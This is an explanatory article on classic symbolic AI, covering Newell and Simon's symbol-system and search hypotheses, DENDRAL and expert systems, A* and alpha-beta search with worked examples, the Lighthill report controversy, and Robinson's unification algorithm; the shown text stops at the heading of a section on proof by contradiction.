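# Classic symbolic AI: heuristic search, unification, expert systems, and why they fell out of favour

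## What was symbolic AI, and what did its builders assume?

Symbolic artificial intelligence is an approach in which a program works on explicit symbols, using search, logic and rules that people write by hand and can read. Examples include a program that looks for a proof by combining axioms and a medical adviser that applies several hundred if-then rules to a patient's test results. The approach took shape in the mid-1950s and led AI research through the 1970s and most of the 1980s. Its commercial form was the expert system, a program that gives specialist advice using rules and facts drawn from human experts. Companies eagerly adopted expert systems in the early 1980s but had largely lost interest by the end of the decade. Researchers then turned increasingly to statistical learning, which sets a program's behaviour by fitting it to data.

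### Symbols, predicates and rules

In symbolic AI, a symbol is a physical pattern, such as some bits in a computer's memory, that can occur as part of a larger pattern. The line `on(block_a, table)` contains three symbols, `on`, `block_a` and `table`. Their order matters, because `on(table, block_a)` would describe a table on top of a block. The standard account comes from Allen Newell and Herbert Simon of Carnegie-Mellon University, who shared the 1975 Turing Award. In *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, the 1976 printing of their award lecture, they called such an arrangement an expression or symbol structure. They defined a physical symbol system as a machine that holds a collection of these structures, together with processes that create, modify, copy and destroy them.

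Suppose a program for stacking blocks stores `on(block_a, table)` and `on(block_b, table)`. To carry out `move(block_a, block_b)`, it finds the expression that places `block_a` on something and replaces it with `on(block_a, block_b)`. No step depends on what a block is, so the program would run the same way if `on` were renamed `g17` throughout its code and data. Newell and Simon called the link between expressions and real objects designation. An expression designates an object if holding the expression lets the system act on the object or makes the system's behaviour depend on the object. For example, a robot arm that reaches for the position stored under `block_a` links that symbol to a real block. Expressions can also designate processes. `move(block_a, block_b)` can be stored as a line of a plan, which the program can inspect and change like any other data and later execute.

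This way of using a machine grew out of decades of work in mathematical logic. Gottlob Frege, and after him Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell, had turned proof into the manipulation of symbols by fixed rules, which could be done without attention to what the symbols meant. Alan Turing's work in the 1930s and the stored-program computers of the 1940s made it possible for machines to do this. Newell and Simon dated the last step to 1956 and the invention of list processing, a way of storing data in which a list can hold the addresses of other lists, so that structures can grow and change shape while the program runs. Colleagues kept asking them which list held the actual data, but none did, since the lists held only symbols that led to other symbol structures.

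Three terms from logic recur throughout the subject. A predicate, such as `on`, names a property or relation, and it produces a statement that is true or false once names fill its places. A variable, such as *x*, stands for any object at all. A logical implication is an if-then statement, false only when its condition holds and its conclusion does not. Here are two implications, which hold for every *x*, *y* and *z*:

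- if `on(x, y)` then `above(x, y)`
- if `on(x, y)` and `above(y, z)` then `above(x, z)`

Given the facts `on(block_a, block_b)` and `on(block_b, table)`, substituting `block_b` for *x* and `table` for *y* in the upper rule yields `above(block_b, table)`. Substituting `block_a`, `block_b` and `table` for the three variables in the lower rule then yields `above(block_a, table)`, a fact that nobody typed in. The same two rules work for a stack of any height, and much of the appeal of the symbolic approach was that a few rules could cover so many cases.

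A learned program gets its behaviour from examples rather than hand-written rules. To catch junk mail, a person might write the rule "if the sender is unknown and the message mentions a lottery, then reject it", which anyone can read, dispute or change. With learning, an engineer instead collects messages that people have already sorted and lets a procedure adjust numerical weights until the program's classifications agree with theirs. The resulting weights may work better than the rule, but no single weight can be read as a reason. The logician Avigad (2025), in *Is Mathematics Obsolete?*, quotes the neural-network researchers Yoshua Bengio, Yann LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton, who describe one tradition that designs rules of inference and symbolic expressions by hand and another that designs by hand only the procedure for changing the strengths of connections in a simulated network. The two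 traditions overlapped, since neural networks were already a topic at AI's founding workshop in 1956, as Avigad notes, and some early symbolic programs adjusted parts of themselves from experience.

### The physical symbol system hypothesis

Newell and Simon generalized from the field's working habits, claiming that a physical symbol system has "the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". They called intelligent action general when it has the same scope as human action and fits the system's ends and the demands of its environment, within some limits of speed and complexity.

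The sufficiency claim is that any large enough physical symbol system can be organised further to show general intelligence. Someone who wants to build an intelligent machine needs only this claim to be true, though it doesn't specify how to organise the symbols. The necessity claim is that any system that shows general intelligence, including a person, will prove on analysis to be a physical symbol system. This claim is much stronger because it rules out every other route to intelligence.

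Both claims go further than the familiar point that a general-purpose computer can carry out any computation someone can specify. Newell and Simon stressed that their claims were about architecture. A neural network running on an ordinary computer therefore does not confirm the hypothesis merely because the computer manipulates symbols. To confirm it, the intelligent system itself must work through structures that designate things.

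Newell and Simon presented the physical symbol system hypothesis as an empirical claim that could turn out false, and they offered separate evidence for necessity and sufficiency. For sufficiency, they pointed to the scores of programs that by 1976 could do something intelligent in some domain. Chess programs had gone from merely legal play to the level of human beginners, and within ten or fifteen years to competing with serious amateurs. If the hypothesis had limits, they wrote, the limits were not yet apparent. This is respectable evidence that symbols suffice for many particular tasks, but much weaker evidence that they suffice for general intelligence, because each program covered its own small domain. The wording "can be organised further" also means that no single failure could count against the claim.

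Newell and Simon's evidence for necessity came from psychology. Researchers recorded people thinking aloud as they solved problems, then wrote symbolic programs to reproduce the steps. Newell and Simon also argued that their account had no rivals, since neither behaviourism nor Gestalt psychology had shown how its mechanisms could produce intelligent behaviour in complex tasks. That argument would hold only until a rival appeared, but within psychology it lasted quite a while. Ohlsson (2012), in *The Problems with Problem Solving*, estimates that the Newell and Simon programme dominated research on problem solving for more than three decades, until the early 1990s. Builders of programs tended to drop the necessity claim. When Lenat and Feigenbaum (1987) restated the hypothesis for an AI audience in *On the Thresholds of Knowledge*, they kept only the sufficiency half and called it an article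 of faith.

### Intelligence as search

Newell and Simon's companion claim, the heuristic search hypothesis, was that a symbol system solves problems by generating symbol structures and progressively modifying them until one is a solution. Stating a problem means supplying a test for solutions and a generator of candidates. In chess the test is easy, since any beginner can recognise checkmate, but nobody has a generator that produces only winning moves. A player must therefore generate possible moves and judge them by rough and often mistaken measures.

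A problem's state space (Newell and Simon wrote "problem space") is the set of all situations it can be in, linked by the moves that lead from one to another. The number of possibilities grows exponentially as the problem gets longer, which is called combinatorial explosion. Because real machines and people have limited resources, their intelligence consists largely in choosing well what to try next. A heuristic is a rule of thumb or estimate that guides this choice. Newell had come across the word as a Stanford undergraduate in the classes of the mathematician George Polya, whose book *How to Solve It* treated discovery as something one could study.

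Newell and Simon based these claims partly on two programs they had written with Cliff Shaw, a programmer at the RAND Corporation, a research institute in California. They first planned to program chess, then turned to geometry and finally to logic. The resulting program, the Logic Theorist, searched for proofs in the propositional calculus, the part of logic that deals with whole statements joined by "and", "or", "not" and "if". According to Simon's memoir of his colleague, *Allen Newell* (1997), they had a hand simulation by 15 December 1955 and a running program in the summer of 1956. The program worked backwards from the theorem towards the axioms. It proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in Whitehead and Russell's *Principia Mathematica* and found a new and better proof of theorem 2.85 (History of Information, *Newell, Simon & Shaw Develop the First Artificial Intelligence Program*). Mechanical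 methods for deciding whether a propositional formula is valid already existed, so the result was interesting because the program found proofs by selective search, much as a student might.

The General Problem Solver, or GPS, was an attempt to build a search method that was not tied to any one subject. In the summer of 1957 Newell and Simon studied the record of one person solving logic problems and drew from it a method they named means-ends analysis. The solver compares the current situation with the goal, finds a difference, selects an operator that usually reduces differences of that kind, applies it, and repeats. For example, suppose the goal is `on(block_a, block_b)`, but `block_a` is on the table with `block_c` on top of it. The difference is the position of `block_a`, and the operator that changes positions is `move`. Since `move` requires a clear block, clearing `block_a` becomes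 a subgoal. The solver achieves it by moving `block_c` to the table, and can then move `block_a` onto `block_b`.

GPS handled several domains, once a person had supplied a state space, a set of operators and a table showing which operators reduce which differences. Its method was general, but much of what made a given problem solvable came from that person's description. According to Simon, GPS would also pile up subgoals until it was far from the original problem, and the program's upper levels could not then bring it back. It never got as far as practical problems.

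### From general methods to specialist knowledge

The main alternative developed at Stanford. In 1965 the computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum and the geneticist Joshua Lederberg, soon joined by Bruce Buchanan and the chemist Carl Djerassi, began work on DENDRAL, a program that infers the structure of an organic molecule from its chemical formula and laboratory measurements. DENDRAL was also a search program, but the team kept adding chemical knowledge to it and observing the effects.

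The compound C₂₀H₄₃N became the standard worked example. Lenat and Feigenbaum report that topology alone allows 42,867,912 candidate structures. The rules of chemical valence leave 14,715,814 of them, and rules of thumb for reading the mass spectrum leave 1,284,792. Further chemical principles reduce the number to 1,074,648. Rules for interpreting nuclear magnetic resonance data, another kind of laboratory measurement, then leave one. With one candidate left, the order of search no longer matters. They remarked that a blind search would need something like 43 million processors for the same gain.

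The figures show that knowledge can take the place of search. They are a weaker measure of how much each kind of knowledge contributes, because the resonance rules came last and acted only on the candidates the others had left. They also cover only one compound, though the paper reports that many problems ended with a single candidate.

Feigenbaum concluded from DENDRAL that a program needs a specialist's knowledge and methods to perform like an expert. He presented this argument in a 1968 talk, published as *On Generality of Problem Solving* (Feigenbaum, Buchanan and Lederberg, 1971). He reasoned that humans are the best general problem solvers known, yet they are weak and shallow problem solvers outside their own specialities. A chess master, for example, is unlikely to be an expert algebraist. An expert's power must therefore come from specialist knowledge and methods. In *The Art of Artificial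 Intelligence* (1977), he made the stronger claim that problem-solving power comes primarily from the specialist's knowledge, and only very secondarily from the generality and power of the inference method, so programs must be "knowledge-rich, even if they are methods-poor".

His best evidence was a program called PUFF, which interprets breathing tests. Its builders took MYCIN, an earlier Stanford program that diagnosed infections, removed the rules about infectious disease and kept the inference engine, the general part that selects and applies rules. They then wrote 55 rules about lungs, which took under 50 hours of an expert's time and under 20 person-weeks of their own. On 150 new cases, PUFF agreed with expert interpretations between about 90 and 100 per cent of the time, depending on the disease and on how close a match counted as agreement. Because the builders kept the same engine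 and changed the rules, this is closer to a controlled comparison than anything in the DENDRAL figures. But both tasks are medical diagnosis, so an engine that suits one could be expected to suit the other, and the experiment doesn't show how much the method matters in areas such as planning or games.

By 1987 the idea had a formal name, the knowledge principle, which held that a system performs at a high level "primarily because of the specific knowledge that it can bring to bear". Lenat and Feigenbaum estimated that many useful tasks are narrow enough for 50 to 1,000 if-then rules to reach the competence of an ordinary practitioner. They conceded that beyond that point knowledge and search are fairly evenly balanced. They counted methods and heuristics as knowledge, along with facts, and suggested that strategies for controlling inference are knowledge too. A principle that broad is hard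 to refute. Its practical force came from a narrower reading, that the way to improve a program is to get more expertise out of people and into rules. Expert systems relied entirely on that reading, and the difficulty of writing expertise down became one of their main problems.

### Outline, 1956 to the 1990s

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1956 | The Dartmouth summer workshop launches AI as a field of research. The Logic Theorist runs on a computer. |
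| 1957–1958 | Newell, Shaw and Simon develop GPS. John McCarthy creates LISP, soon the standard programming language of AI. |
| 1965 | Work on DENDRAL begins at Stanford. |
| 1970s | Optimism fades. In Britain the Lighthill report (1973) argues that successes on toy problems will not scale up, and funding shrinks there and in the United States: the first "AI winter", a period of reduced money and interest. Stanford researchers build MYCIN. |
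| 1976–1977 | Newell and Simon publish the physical symbol system hypothesis. Feigenbaum argues for knowledge over method. |
| By 1981 | Digital Equipment Corporation is using XCON, called R1 in its research version, to configure customers' computers. |
| Early 1980s | Japan's government starts the Fifth Generation project, which aims at parallel, logic-based computers for expert systems. Companies invest heavily in expert systems. |
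| Late 1980s | The expert-system boom ends and a second AI winter sets in. Some historians date it from about 1988, others from the start of the 1990s. |
| 1990s | Machine learning gains ground on specialised tasks such as image recognition and language processing. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue, a symbolic program, beats the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in a six-game match. |

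## How does heuristic search find a solution, and where does it break down?

To search a state space, a program needs a start state, a goal test and a set of operators, which are the permitted moves from one state to another. In the 8-puzzle, for example, eight numbered tiles sit in a three-by-three frame with one empty square. A state is an arrangement of the tiles, an operator slides a neighbouring tile into the empty square, and the goal is the arrangement with the tiles in numerical order. The program generates states by applying the operators, beginning with the start state, so nobody has to list them in advance. Expanding a state means applying every operator that fits it to produce all its successors.

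### The cost of searching blindly

The branching factor, *b*, is the average number of successors a state has. A blind search uses no information about which successors are promising. The simplest version, breadth-first search, expands the start state, then every state one move away, then every state two moves away, until it finds a goal. There are *b* states one move from the start, *b*² at two moves and *b*ᵈ at *d* moves. The last layer contains more states than all the earlier ones together, so finding a solution *d* moves deep takes about *b*ᵈ steps. With ten successors per state and a solution six moves away, the program may generate 1,111,111 states, a million of them in the last layer. If the solution is twelve moves away, the total passes a trillion.

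Faster hardware helps little against this kind of growth. A machine a thousand times faster can search three moves deeper when *b* is 10, and about two moves deeper when *b* is 35, the usual figure for chess. Remembering states already visited helps more, since many sequences of moves lead to the same state. The 8-puzzle has only 181,440 reachable arrangements, so a computer can check them all. The four-by-four version has about ten trillion, and the five-by-five version about 8 × 10²⁴. A method that works perfectly on a small problem can therefore be useless on a somewhat larger one.

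### The A* algorithm

*A Formal Basis for the Heuristic Determination of Minimum Cost Paths* (Hart, Nilsson and Raphael, 1968) describes two approaches to such problems in the 1960s. Mathematicians had procedures that were sure to find the lowest-cost path, but they cared less about how much computing the procedures needed. AI researchers used special knowledge of a problem to reduce the computing, but generally could not guarantee the lowest-cost path. Hart, Nilsson and Raphael, of the Stanford Research Institute, wanted to keep the guarantee while reducing the computing. Their algorithm, A*, came out of work on Shakey, a mobile robot meant to plan its own actions. According to Wikipedia's article on A*, Nilsson first proposed a method that used only the estimated distance remaining, and Raphael suggested adding the distance already covered.

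For any state *n*, *g*(*n*) is the cost of the cheapest route to *n* found so far, and *h*(*n*) is an estimate of the cost from *n* to the nearest goal. Their sum, *f*(*n*) = *g*(*n*) + *h*(*n*), estimates the cost of the best solution that passes through *n*. The program keeps a list of open states, which it has reached but not yet expanded, and proceeds as follows.

1. Put the start state on the open list.
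2. Take the open state with the smallest *f*. If there is a tie, prefer a goal.
3. If that state is a goal, stop, and trace the route back to the start.
4. Otherwise close the state and expand it. For each successor that is new, or that this route reaches more cheaply than before, record the new *g* and the state it came from, and put it on the open list. Return to step 2.

A small example has a start S, a goal G and three places, A, B and C, between them. The connections and their costs are S–A 1, S–B 4, A–B 2, A–C 5, B–C 1 and C–G 3. The estimates *h* are 6 for S, 5 for A, 3 for B, 2 for C and 0 for G.

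| State expanded | Open states afterwards, with *g* + *h* = *f* |
|---|---|
| S | A: 1 + 5 = 6; B: 4 + 3 = 7 |
| A | B: 3 + 3 = 6; C: 6 + 2 = 8 |
| B | C: 4 + 2 = 6 |
| C | G: 7 + 0 = 7 |

G is now the only open state, so the program takes it and stops. It returns S–A–B–C–G, the lowest-cost route, with a cost of 7. Along the way it found two better routes, cutting the cost of reaching B from 4 to 3 by going through A, and the cost of reaching C from 6 to 4 by going through B.

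Changing only *h*(B) to 10 makes it overestimate the true cost from B to the goal, which is 4. Expanding S gives A an *f* of 6 and B an *f* of 14. Expanding A lowers B to 3 + 10 = 13 and adds C to the list at 6 + 2 = 8. The program then expands C, which gives G a total of 9. Since 9 is less than 13, it selects G next and returns S–A–C–G at a cost of 9. It never expands B, so it misses the path through B that reaches C at a cost of 4 instead of 6.

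### Why an underestimate is safe

A* always finds the cheapest path if *h* never overestimates, a condition called admissibility. Suppose the cheapest solution costs 7 and the program is about to stop at a goal it has reached for 9. Consider the last state on the cheapest path that the program has closed with its correct *g*. When the program expanded that state, it put the next state on the path on the open list, also with its correct *g*, and that next state is still open. Its *h* is no more than the true remaining cost, so its *f* is at most 7. The goal's *f* is 9, because *h* is zero at a goal. The program always takes the smallest *f*, so it would have taken the open state before the goal. The same contradiction follows whenever the goal was reached for more than the cheapest cost. The argument fails when *h*(B) is 10, because this overestimates the remaining cost and gives B an *f*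 of 13 even though B is on the cheapest path.

To ensure that the search also ends, Hart and colleagues required every move to cost at least some fixed positive amount. For any state far enough from the start, the cost of reaching it is then enough to raise its *f* above the cost of the cheapest solution, so the program never expands it.

They also proved that A* is efficient, in a limited sense. The proof needs the estimates to be consistent, meaning that the estimate for one state is never greater than the cost of moving to another state plus the estimate there. Then any other algorithm that guarantees the lowest-cost path, and has no more information about the problem, must expand every state that A* expands, apart from some cases where values of *f* tie. The theorem counts only expanded states. It leaves out the time spent computing *h*, which they pointed out can outweigh the saving,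 and the memory A* uses. A* has to store every state it reaches, so on large problems it often runs out of memory before time.

The example above is too small to show how the estimates reduce the search, since the program would expand the same four states if every estimate were zero. In a larger example, the goal lies ten squares due east of the start on an open square grid, and moves are allowed in four directions. With *h* at zero, the program expands all 181 squares within nine moves of the start. If *h* counts the rows and columns still to cross, the program expands only the ten squares on the straight line to the goal.

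### Where estimates come from

The standard example in the 1968 paper is a road map. A road between two cities can't be shorter than the straight line between them, so the straight-line distance never overestimates the remaining distance. A program can compute it from the map coordinates. If the goal is *x* miles east and *y* miles north, the estimate is √(*x*² + *y*²). Hart, Nilsson and Raphael also considered (*x* + *y*)/2, which is quicker to compute and also never overestimates, though the search will usually expand a few more cities. Their third candidate, *x* + *y*, can overestimate. The search often still finds the best route with it, and does less work, so it may be preferable when an occasional longer route is acceptable.

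Straight-line distance is the exact answer to an easier problem, in which the traveller may leave the road. Most good estimates arise in the same way, by relaxing the rules. Every solution to the real problem is still a solution to the relaxed one, so the cheapest relaxed solution can't cost more than the cheapest real one, and the estimate is automatically safe. In the 8-puzzle, a tile may move to another square if that square is adjacent and empty. Here is a position on the left with the goal on the right:

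```
1 2 3        1 2 3
4 _ 8        4 5 6
7 6 5        7 8 _
```

If we drop both conditions, so that a tile can jump anywhere, the puzzle takes three moves, one for each misplaced tile. If we drop only the condition that the square must be empty, tiles can slide over one another, and the puzzle takes six moves, two each for the 5, the 6 and the 8. The real puzzle also takes six moves from here. Neither estimate ever exceeds the true number of moves, but the distance estimate is never lower than the misplaced-tile count, so it guides the search at least as well and usually much better.

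### Games and alpha-beta pruning

In a two-player game, the opponent picks every other move, so a winning sequence of moves is little use if the opponent can deviate from it. To allow for this, minimax search looks ahead a fixed number of moves, counting each player's turn separately, and scores each final position with an evaluation function, which estimates how good the position is for the program. It then works backwards, taking the lowest score where the opponent is to move and the highest where the program is to move.

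Suppose the program can play X, Y or Z, and the opponent has three replies to each. The replies to X lead to scores of 4, 7 and 6, the replies to Y to 1, 8 and 5, and the replies to Z to 9, 5 and 2. The opponent will choose the reply with the lowest score, so X is worth 4, Y 1 and Z 2, and the program plays X.

Alpha-beta pruning gets the same answer while scoring fewer positions. After finding that X is worth 4, the program scores the first reply to Y and gets 1. Y can't be worth more than 1, whatever the other two replies lead to, so the program skips them. It has to score all three replies to Z because the one that refutes the move, with a score of 2, comes last. In total, it scores seven of the nine positions. It would have scored five if the 2 had come first.

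The saving therefore depends on the order in which the program looks at moves. A typical chess position offers about 35 moves, so looking six moves ahead by plain minimax means scoring 35⁶ positions, about 1.8 billion. If the program always looks at the best move first, alpha-beta scores only 2 × 35³ − 1, about 86,000, but with the worst ordering it scores all 1.8 billion. The exponent halves in the best case because the program needs only one strong reply to each move to show that a line of play is bad, so the full branching factor applies only at every other level. With the same perfect ordering, a program could look twelve moves ahead by scoring 3.7 billion positions, about twice as many as plain minimax scores for six. No program has perfect ordering, because one that always knew the best move would not need to search, but rules of thumb such as trying captures first recover much of the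 benefit.

Even the best case is exponential, and the same is true of A* in most problems. As solutions get longer, the number of states A* expands in a tree-like state space grows exponentially unless the error in the heuristic *h* stays very small.

Route-finding, sliding tiles and chess have exact rules, which give a program a complete list of moves and a clear test of success. Making a decent dinner from whatever is in a stranger's kitchen comes with no such list or test. Someone would have to decide what counts as a state (whether it includes the sharpness of the knife, for example), which actions to list, and what makes a dinner decent. Without exact rules, there is nothing to relax to derive a heuristic, and no obvious way to measure how far the cook still has to go. The programs of the 1960s mostly avoided such tasks by working in miniature worlds, and a British critic objected to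 this in the early 1970s.

### The Lighthill report and the replies

In 1971 Brian Flowers asked Sir James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician known for his work on fluid flow, for an outsider's view of AI. Flowers was head of the Science Research Council, which paid for most university science in Britain. Grant applications were increasing, and researchers at Edinburgh, one of the country's two main centres for AI, were pressing for an expensive American computer. Lighthill spent about two months on his survey. The *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973) contains the survey and four replies.

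Lighthill divided the field into three parts: practical automation, computer models of the brain and nervous system, and a middle part meant to connect them. He called the middle part "building robots", though it included programs that played chess or stacked imaginary blocks. He found respectable but disappointing work in the outer two and very little to justify the middle one. He singled out one general cause of the disappointments, "failure to recognise the implications of the combinatorial explosion".

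He argued, roughly, that the number of ways to combine pieces of knowledge grows explosively with the amount of knowledge, so a general method that copes with a tabletop of blocks will fail on anything much larger, even on faster computers. Theorem proving by general logical methods had already failed in this way. The programs that worked, such as DENDRAL, relied on a great deal of detailed knowledge that people had put in about one kind of problem, so in his view the intelligence was mostly human. After some twenty-five years of research, chess programs played like county club players, and even that owed more to the people who had devised the evaluation function than to the machine's speed and reliability. He concluded that it was unrealistic to expect, within the twentieth century, a general system that could organise a large body of knowledge for itself.

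Lighthill tested this against the most admired program of the day, written by Terry Winograd at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which conversed in English about coloured blocks on a table. He praised it warmly but noted that a large computer was only just powerful enough for a slow conversation about a very small world, and he expected the method to fail in a larger one.

Stuart Sutherland, a psychologist at Sussex, the other main centre, replied that AI researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion for years. He argued that learning how to express human knowledge as heuristics was a scientific aim in itself, whoever supplied the knowledge. He thought nobody could yet tell how well heuristics would work with large bodies of knowledge, and admitted that no one knew how to make a program invent its own heuristics.

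Roger Needham, a Cambridge computer scientist, mostly agreed with Lighthill but produced the strongest counterexample. He wrote that if there were no general principles for using heuristics, the Hart-Nilsson-Raphael theorem should not exist. The theorem also undercuts Lighthill's claim that a program searching a graph needs a stored human estimate of how near each node is to the goal, because a program can calculate the straight-line distance with a formula and a map. Still, Needham doubted that there were many more such principles to find.

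Donald Michie, who led the Edinburgh group, named alpha-beta pruning among the general methods the field had produced, and complained that Lighthill had not asked the leading Americans for their opinions. One of those Americans, John McCarthy of Stanford, the creator of LISP, argued against Lighthill in a televised debate in June 1973 and the next year in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*. He wrote that the field had recognised the combinatorial explosion from the beginning, and that a heuristic, in the usual sense, was a device for reducing it. He conceded that some people had been briefly over-optimistic about general heuristics for proving theorems. His larger complaint was that Lighthill's three categories left out the main subject of AI, the structure of information and of problem solving, whether in people or machines.

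McCarthy also thought Lighthill had misread the chess programs. Experiments had shown that the choice of which lines of play to examine mattered more than how a program scored the final positions. Programs usually blundered because they had not examined the right line. But McCarthy thought that to reach master level, a program would need better search and also ways to represent the patterns players see on the board and to split a position into smaller problems. He lost a £250 bet that programs would rise above the level of experienced amateurs by 1978.

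Lighthill and McCarthy agreed more than the tone of their exchange suggests. Neither believed in blind search, and McCarthy also criticized colleagues who announced that a program had done something new without explaining how, or who expected each new general formalism to solve everything. They disagreed about whether guiding search was a subject in its own right or only a by-product of work on chemistry, chess and other applications. The results available in 1973 supported Lighthill, since the successes were narrow. But A* and alpha-beta are general methods that came out of the kind of research he wanted to stop treating as a single field.

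### What happened to British funding

The report was damaging. Money for basic AI research in Britain quickly dried up, according to *Brain boxes* (Bushell, 2025), an account by an archivist at the Royal Society. Confidence among British academics and at the research council stayed low for almost a decade. The next large effort began with a meeting in September 1982, which led to the work on knowledge-based systems in the government's Alvey Programme. Neither account gives the size of the cut.

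It is harder to say how much of this Lighthill caused. The council commissioned his report because it already doubted that AI was delivering what its advocates had promised. Meanwhile, members of the Edinburgh department were arguing over administration and access to computers. The psychologist Richard Gregory had left in 1970, and Christopher Longuet-Higgins, who had helped set up the department's research on the mind, sided with Lighthill and moved to Sussex in 1974. In *What is science for?*, Agar (2020) used Lighthill's papers to show that the council had given him some initial direction for this apparently independent report. Agar also traces the report's criticisms to Lighthill's career-long belief that the best research stays close to practical problems. Lighthill claimed in 1982 that the reorganisation after his report had helped AI at Edinburgh to flourish.

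The damage does not seem to have reached the field as a whole. Haigh, a historian of computing, points out that the AI group of the US-based Association for Computing Machinery grew from 1,241 members in 1973 to 3,500 in 1978. Membership measures interest rather than funding, so the large laboratories could still have faced real cuts.

### How the charge has held up

Lighthill was right that the combinatorial explosion is a lasting problem. Complexity theorists later proved that finding a shortest solution to the sliding-tile puzzle on a frame of any size is NP-hard. This means that no algorithm can do it in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the frame, unless the very widely held conjecture that P ≠ NP is false. Lighthill was also right that in the short run programs would succeed by using detailed knowledge of one subject, as Feigenbaum was already arguing from inside the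 field. The general system that Lighthill thought unrealistic had still not been built by the end of the century.

Lighthill had recommended chess as a test for anyone choosing between his view and the optimists'. The test went against him in 1997, twenty-five years after he wrote, when Deep Blue beat the world champion. It used the approach he had played down, a deep search with an evaluation function that people had largely built and tuned, on very fast hardware. A search whose computation grows exponentially with depth can still be feasible at the depth a task requires, and Lighthill's general argument gave no way to determine that depth.

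Lighthill also assumed that heuristics would have to come from people. From the late 1990s, planning programs derived their own estimates by automatically relaxing the problems they were given, and later game programs learned to evaluate positions by playing against themselves. Programs that learned from examples eventually succeeded at handwriting recognition, which he thought completely out of reach, and machine translation, for which he saw little future. Learning from examples also eventually produced the general-purpose program that he had described as being as remote as ever.

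## How do unification and resolution let a program reason with general statements?

Route-finding and chess programs search through particular situations. Other questions depend on general statements about all objects of some kind, such as the rule that a block on top of another block is also above it. To apply that rule to `block_a`, a program needs a procedure for finding what to put in place of the rule's variables, even in a stack of two blocks, where the right values are obvious to a person.

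### From pattern matching to unification

The simplest procedure is pattern matching. The program compares a condition such as `on(X, Y)` with a fact such as `on(block_a, block_b)`, symbol by symbol from the left. (Capital letters mark variables.) The two `on`s match, `X` takes the value `block_a` and `Y` takes `block_b`. A variable keeps its value, so the pattern `on(X, X)` doesn't match this fact. Only the pattern contains variables, which is enough for a program that applies rules to a list of particular facts.

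Unification finds values for the variables in two expressions that make the expressions identical, even when both contain variables. Suppose a program stores the statement that everyone trusts their own mother as `trusts(X, mother(X))`, and a user asks whom Ann trusts with `trusts(ann, W)`. The expressions become identical if `X` is `ann` and `W` is `mother(ann)`. Unification gets the value of `X` from the question and the value of `W` from the stored statement.

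The standard definitions and the first widely used algorithm come from Robinson's 1965 paper, *A Machine-Oriented Logic Based on the Resolution Principle*. It defines a term as either a variable or a function symbol followed by the right number of terms. A constant such as `ann` is a function symbol that takes no terms. Function symbols compute nothing here, so `mother(ann)` simply refers to Ann's mother, whose name the program may not have. A substitution is a finite set of replacements of variables by terms, with at most one replacement per variable.

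A unifier of two expressions is a substitution that makes them identical. The most general unifier restricts the variables no more than necessary. For example, `trusts(ann, W)` and `trusts(V, U)` become identical if `ann` replaces `V` and `U` replaces `W`. Setting both `W` and `U` to `bob` would also work, but it would rule out everyone else Ann might trust. Robinson proved that if two expressions have a unifier, they have a most general one, and that every other unifier can be obtained from it by replacing more variables. A program can therefore keep one unifier instead of what may be infinitely many.

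For two expressions, Robinson's algorithm goes as follows.

1. Start with an empty substitution.
2. Apply the substitution to both expressions. If they are now identical, stop. The substitution is their most general unifier.
3. Otherwise, read both expressions from the left until they differ, and take the term that begins at that point in each.
4. If neither term is a variable, stop, because the expressions have no unifier. Stop also if one term is a variable that occurs inside the other. Otherwise replace the variable by the other term, including in any values already found, add this replacement to the substitution and go back to step 2.

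Each round eliminates one variable, and there are only finitely many, so the algorithm always ends. The example below applies it to `p(X, f(X), Z)` and `p(g(Y), W, Y)`.

| Round | Terms that differ | Replacement | The expressions afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `X` and `g(Y)` | `X = g(Y)` | `p(g(Y), f(g(Y)), Z)` and `p(g(Y), W, Y)` |
| 2 | `f(g(Y))` and `W` | `W = f(g(Y))` | `p(g(Y), f(g(Y)), Z)` and `p(g(Y), f(g(Y)), Y)` |
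| 3 | `Z` and `Y` | `Z = Y` | `p(g(Y), f(g(Y)), Y)` for both |

The answer is `X = g(Y)`, `W = f(g(Y))`, `Z = Y`. Nothing fixes the value of `Y`, so it stays a variable. In the third round the program could have replaced `Y` by `Z` instead, which would have changed only the variable's name in the answer.

### The occurs check

The test in step 4 for whether a variable occurs inside the other term is called the occurs check. Without it, a program unifying `X` with `f(X)` would replace `X` with `f(X)`, which turns the second term into `f(f(X))`. The second term always has one more `f` than the first, however often the program repeats the replacement, so no finite term is a solution.

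The check is slow because the program has to read through the whole term every time a variable gets a value. Without the check, it only has to store a pointer to the term, which takes one step whatever the term's length. Prolog, the main programming language built on unification, therefore usually leaves the check out. Most programs never need it, but one that does can end up with a term that contains itself, and printing or comparing that term may run forever.

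A program without the check can also reach false conclusions. Suppose it stores "everybody loves somebody" as `loves(X, s(X))`, where `s(X)` stands for a person whom `X` loves, and a user asks whether it follows that there is one person whom everybody loves. This becomes a search for a `Y` such that `loves(d(Y), Y)`, where `d(Y)` stands for somebody who doesn't love `Y`, if such a person exists. If even `d(Y)` loves `Y`, everyone does. Unifying the two expressions sets `X` to `d(Y)` and then compares `s(d(Y))` with `Y`. The occurs check correctly stops the program here, since each person may love someone different. Without the check, the program sets `Y` to `s(d(Y))` and answers yes.

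The Prolog standard includes a separate operation that unifies with the occurs check, and several current systems let the programmer turn the check on for every unification.

### Answers that are too long to write out

Even a correct answer can be large enough to cause trouble. One example is the chain of equations `X1 = g(X0, X0)`, `X2 = g(X1, X1)`, `X3 = g(X2, X2)` and so on. Written out in full, `X1` contains two copies of `X0`, `X2` contains four and `X10` contains 1,024. After thirty of these short equations, `X30` contains more than a billion.

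Instead of writing expressions out in full, the program can store one record for each `g`, with two pointers to the record for the previous variable. `X30` then takes 30 records, plus one for `X0`. The program must also avoid going through a shared record again each time it meets a pointer to it, or the time would still grow exponentially. Robinson's original algorithm worked on expressions written out in full and could take exponential time. In 1976 Paterson and Wegman, and independently Martelli and Montanari, found algorithms whose time grows only in proportion to the size of the problem. Speed matters because a theorem prover may unify millions of expressions, and compilers also use unification to infer the types of values in a program.

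### Proof by contradiction

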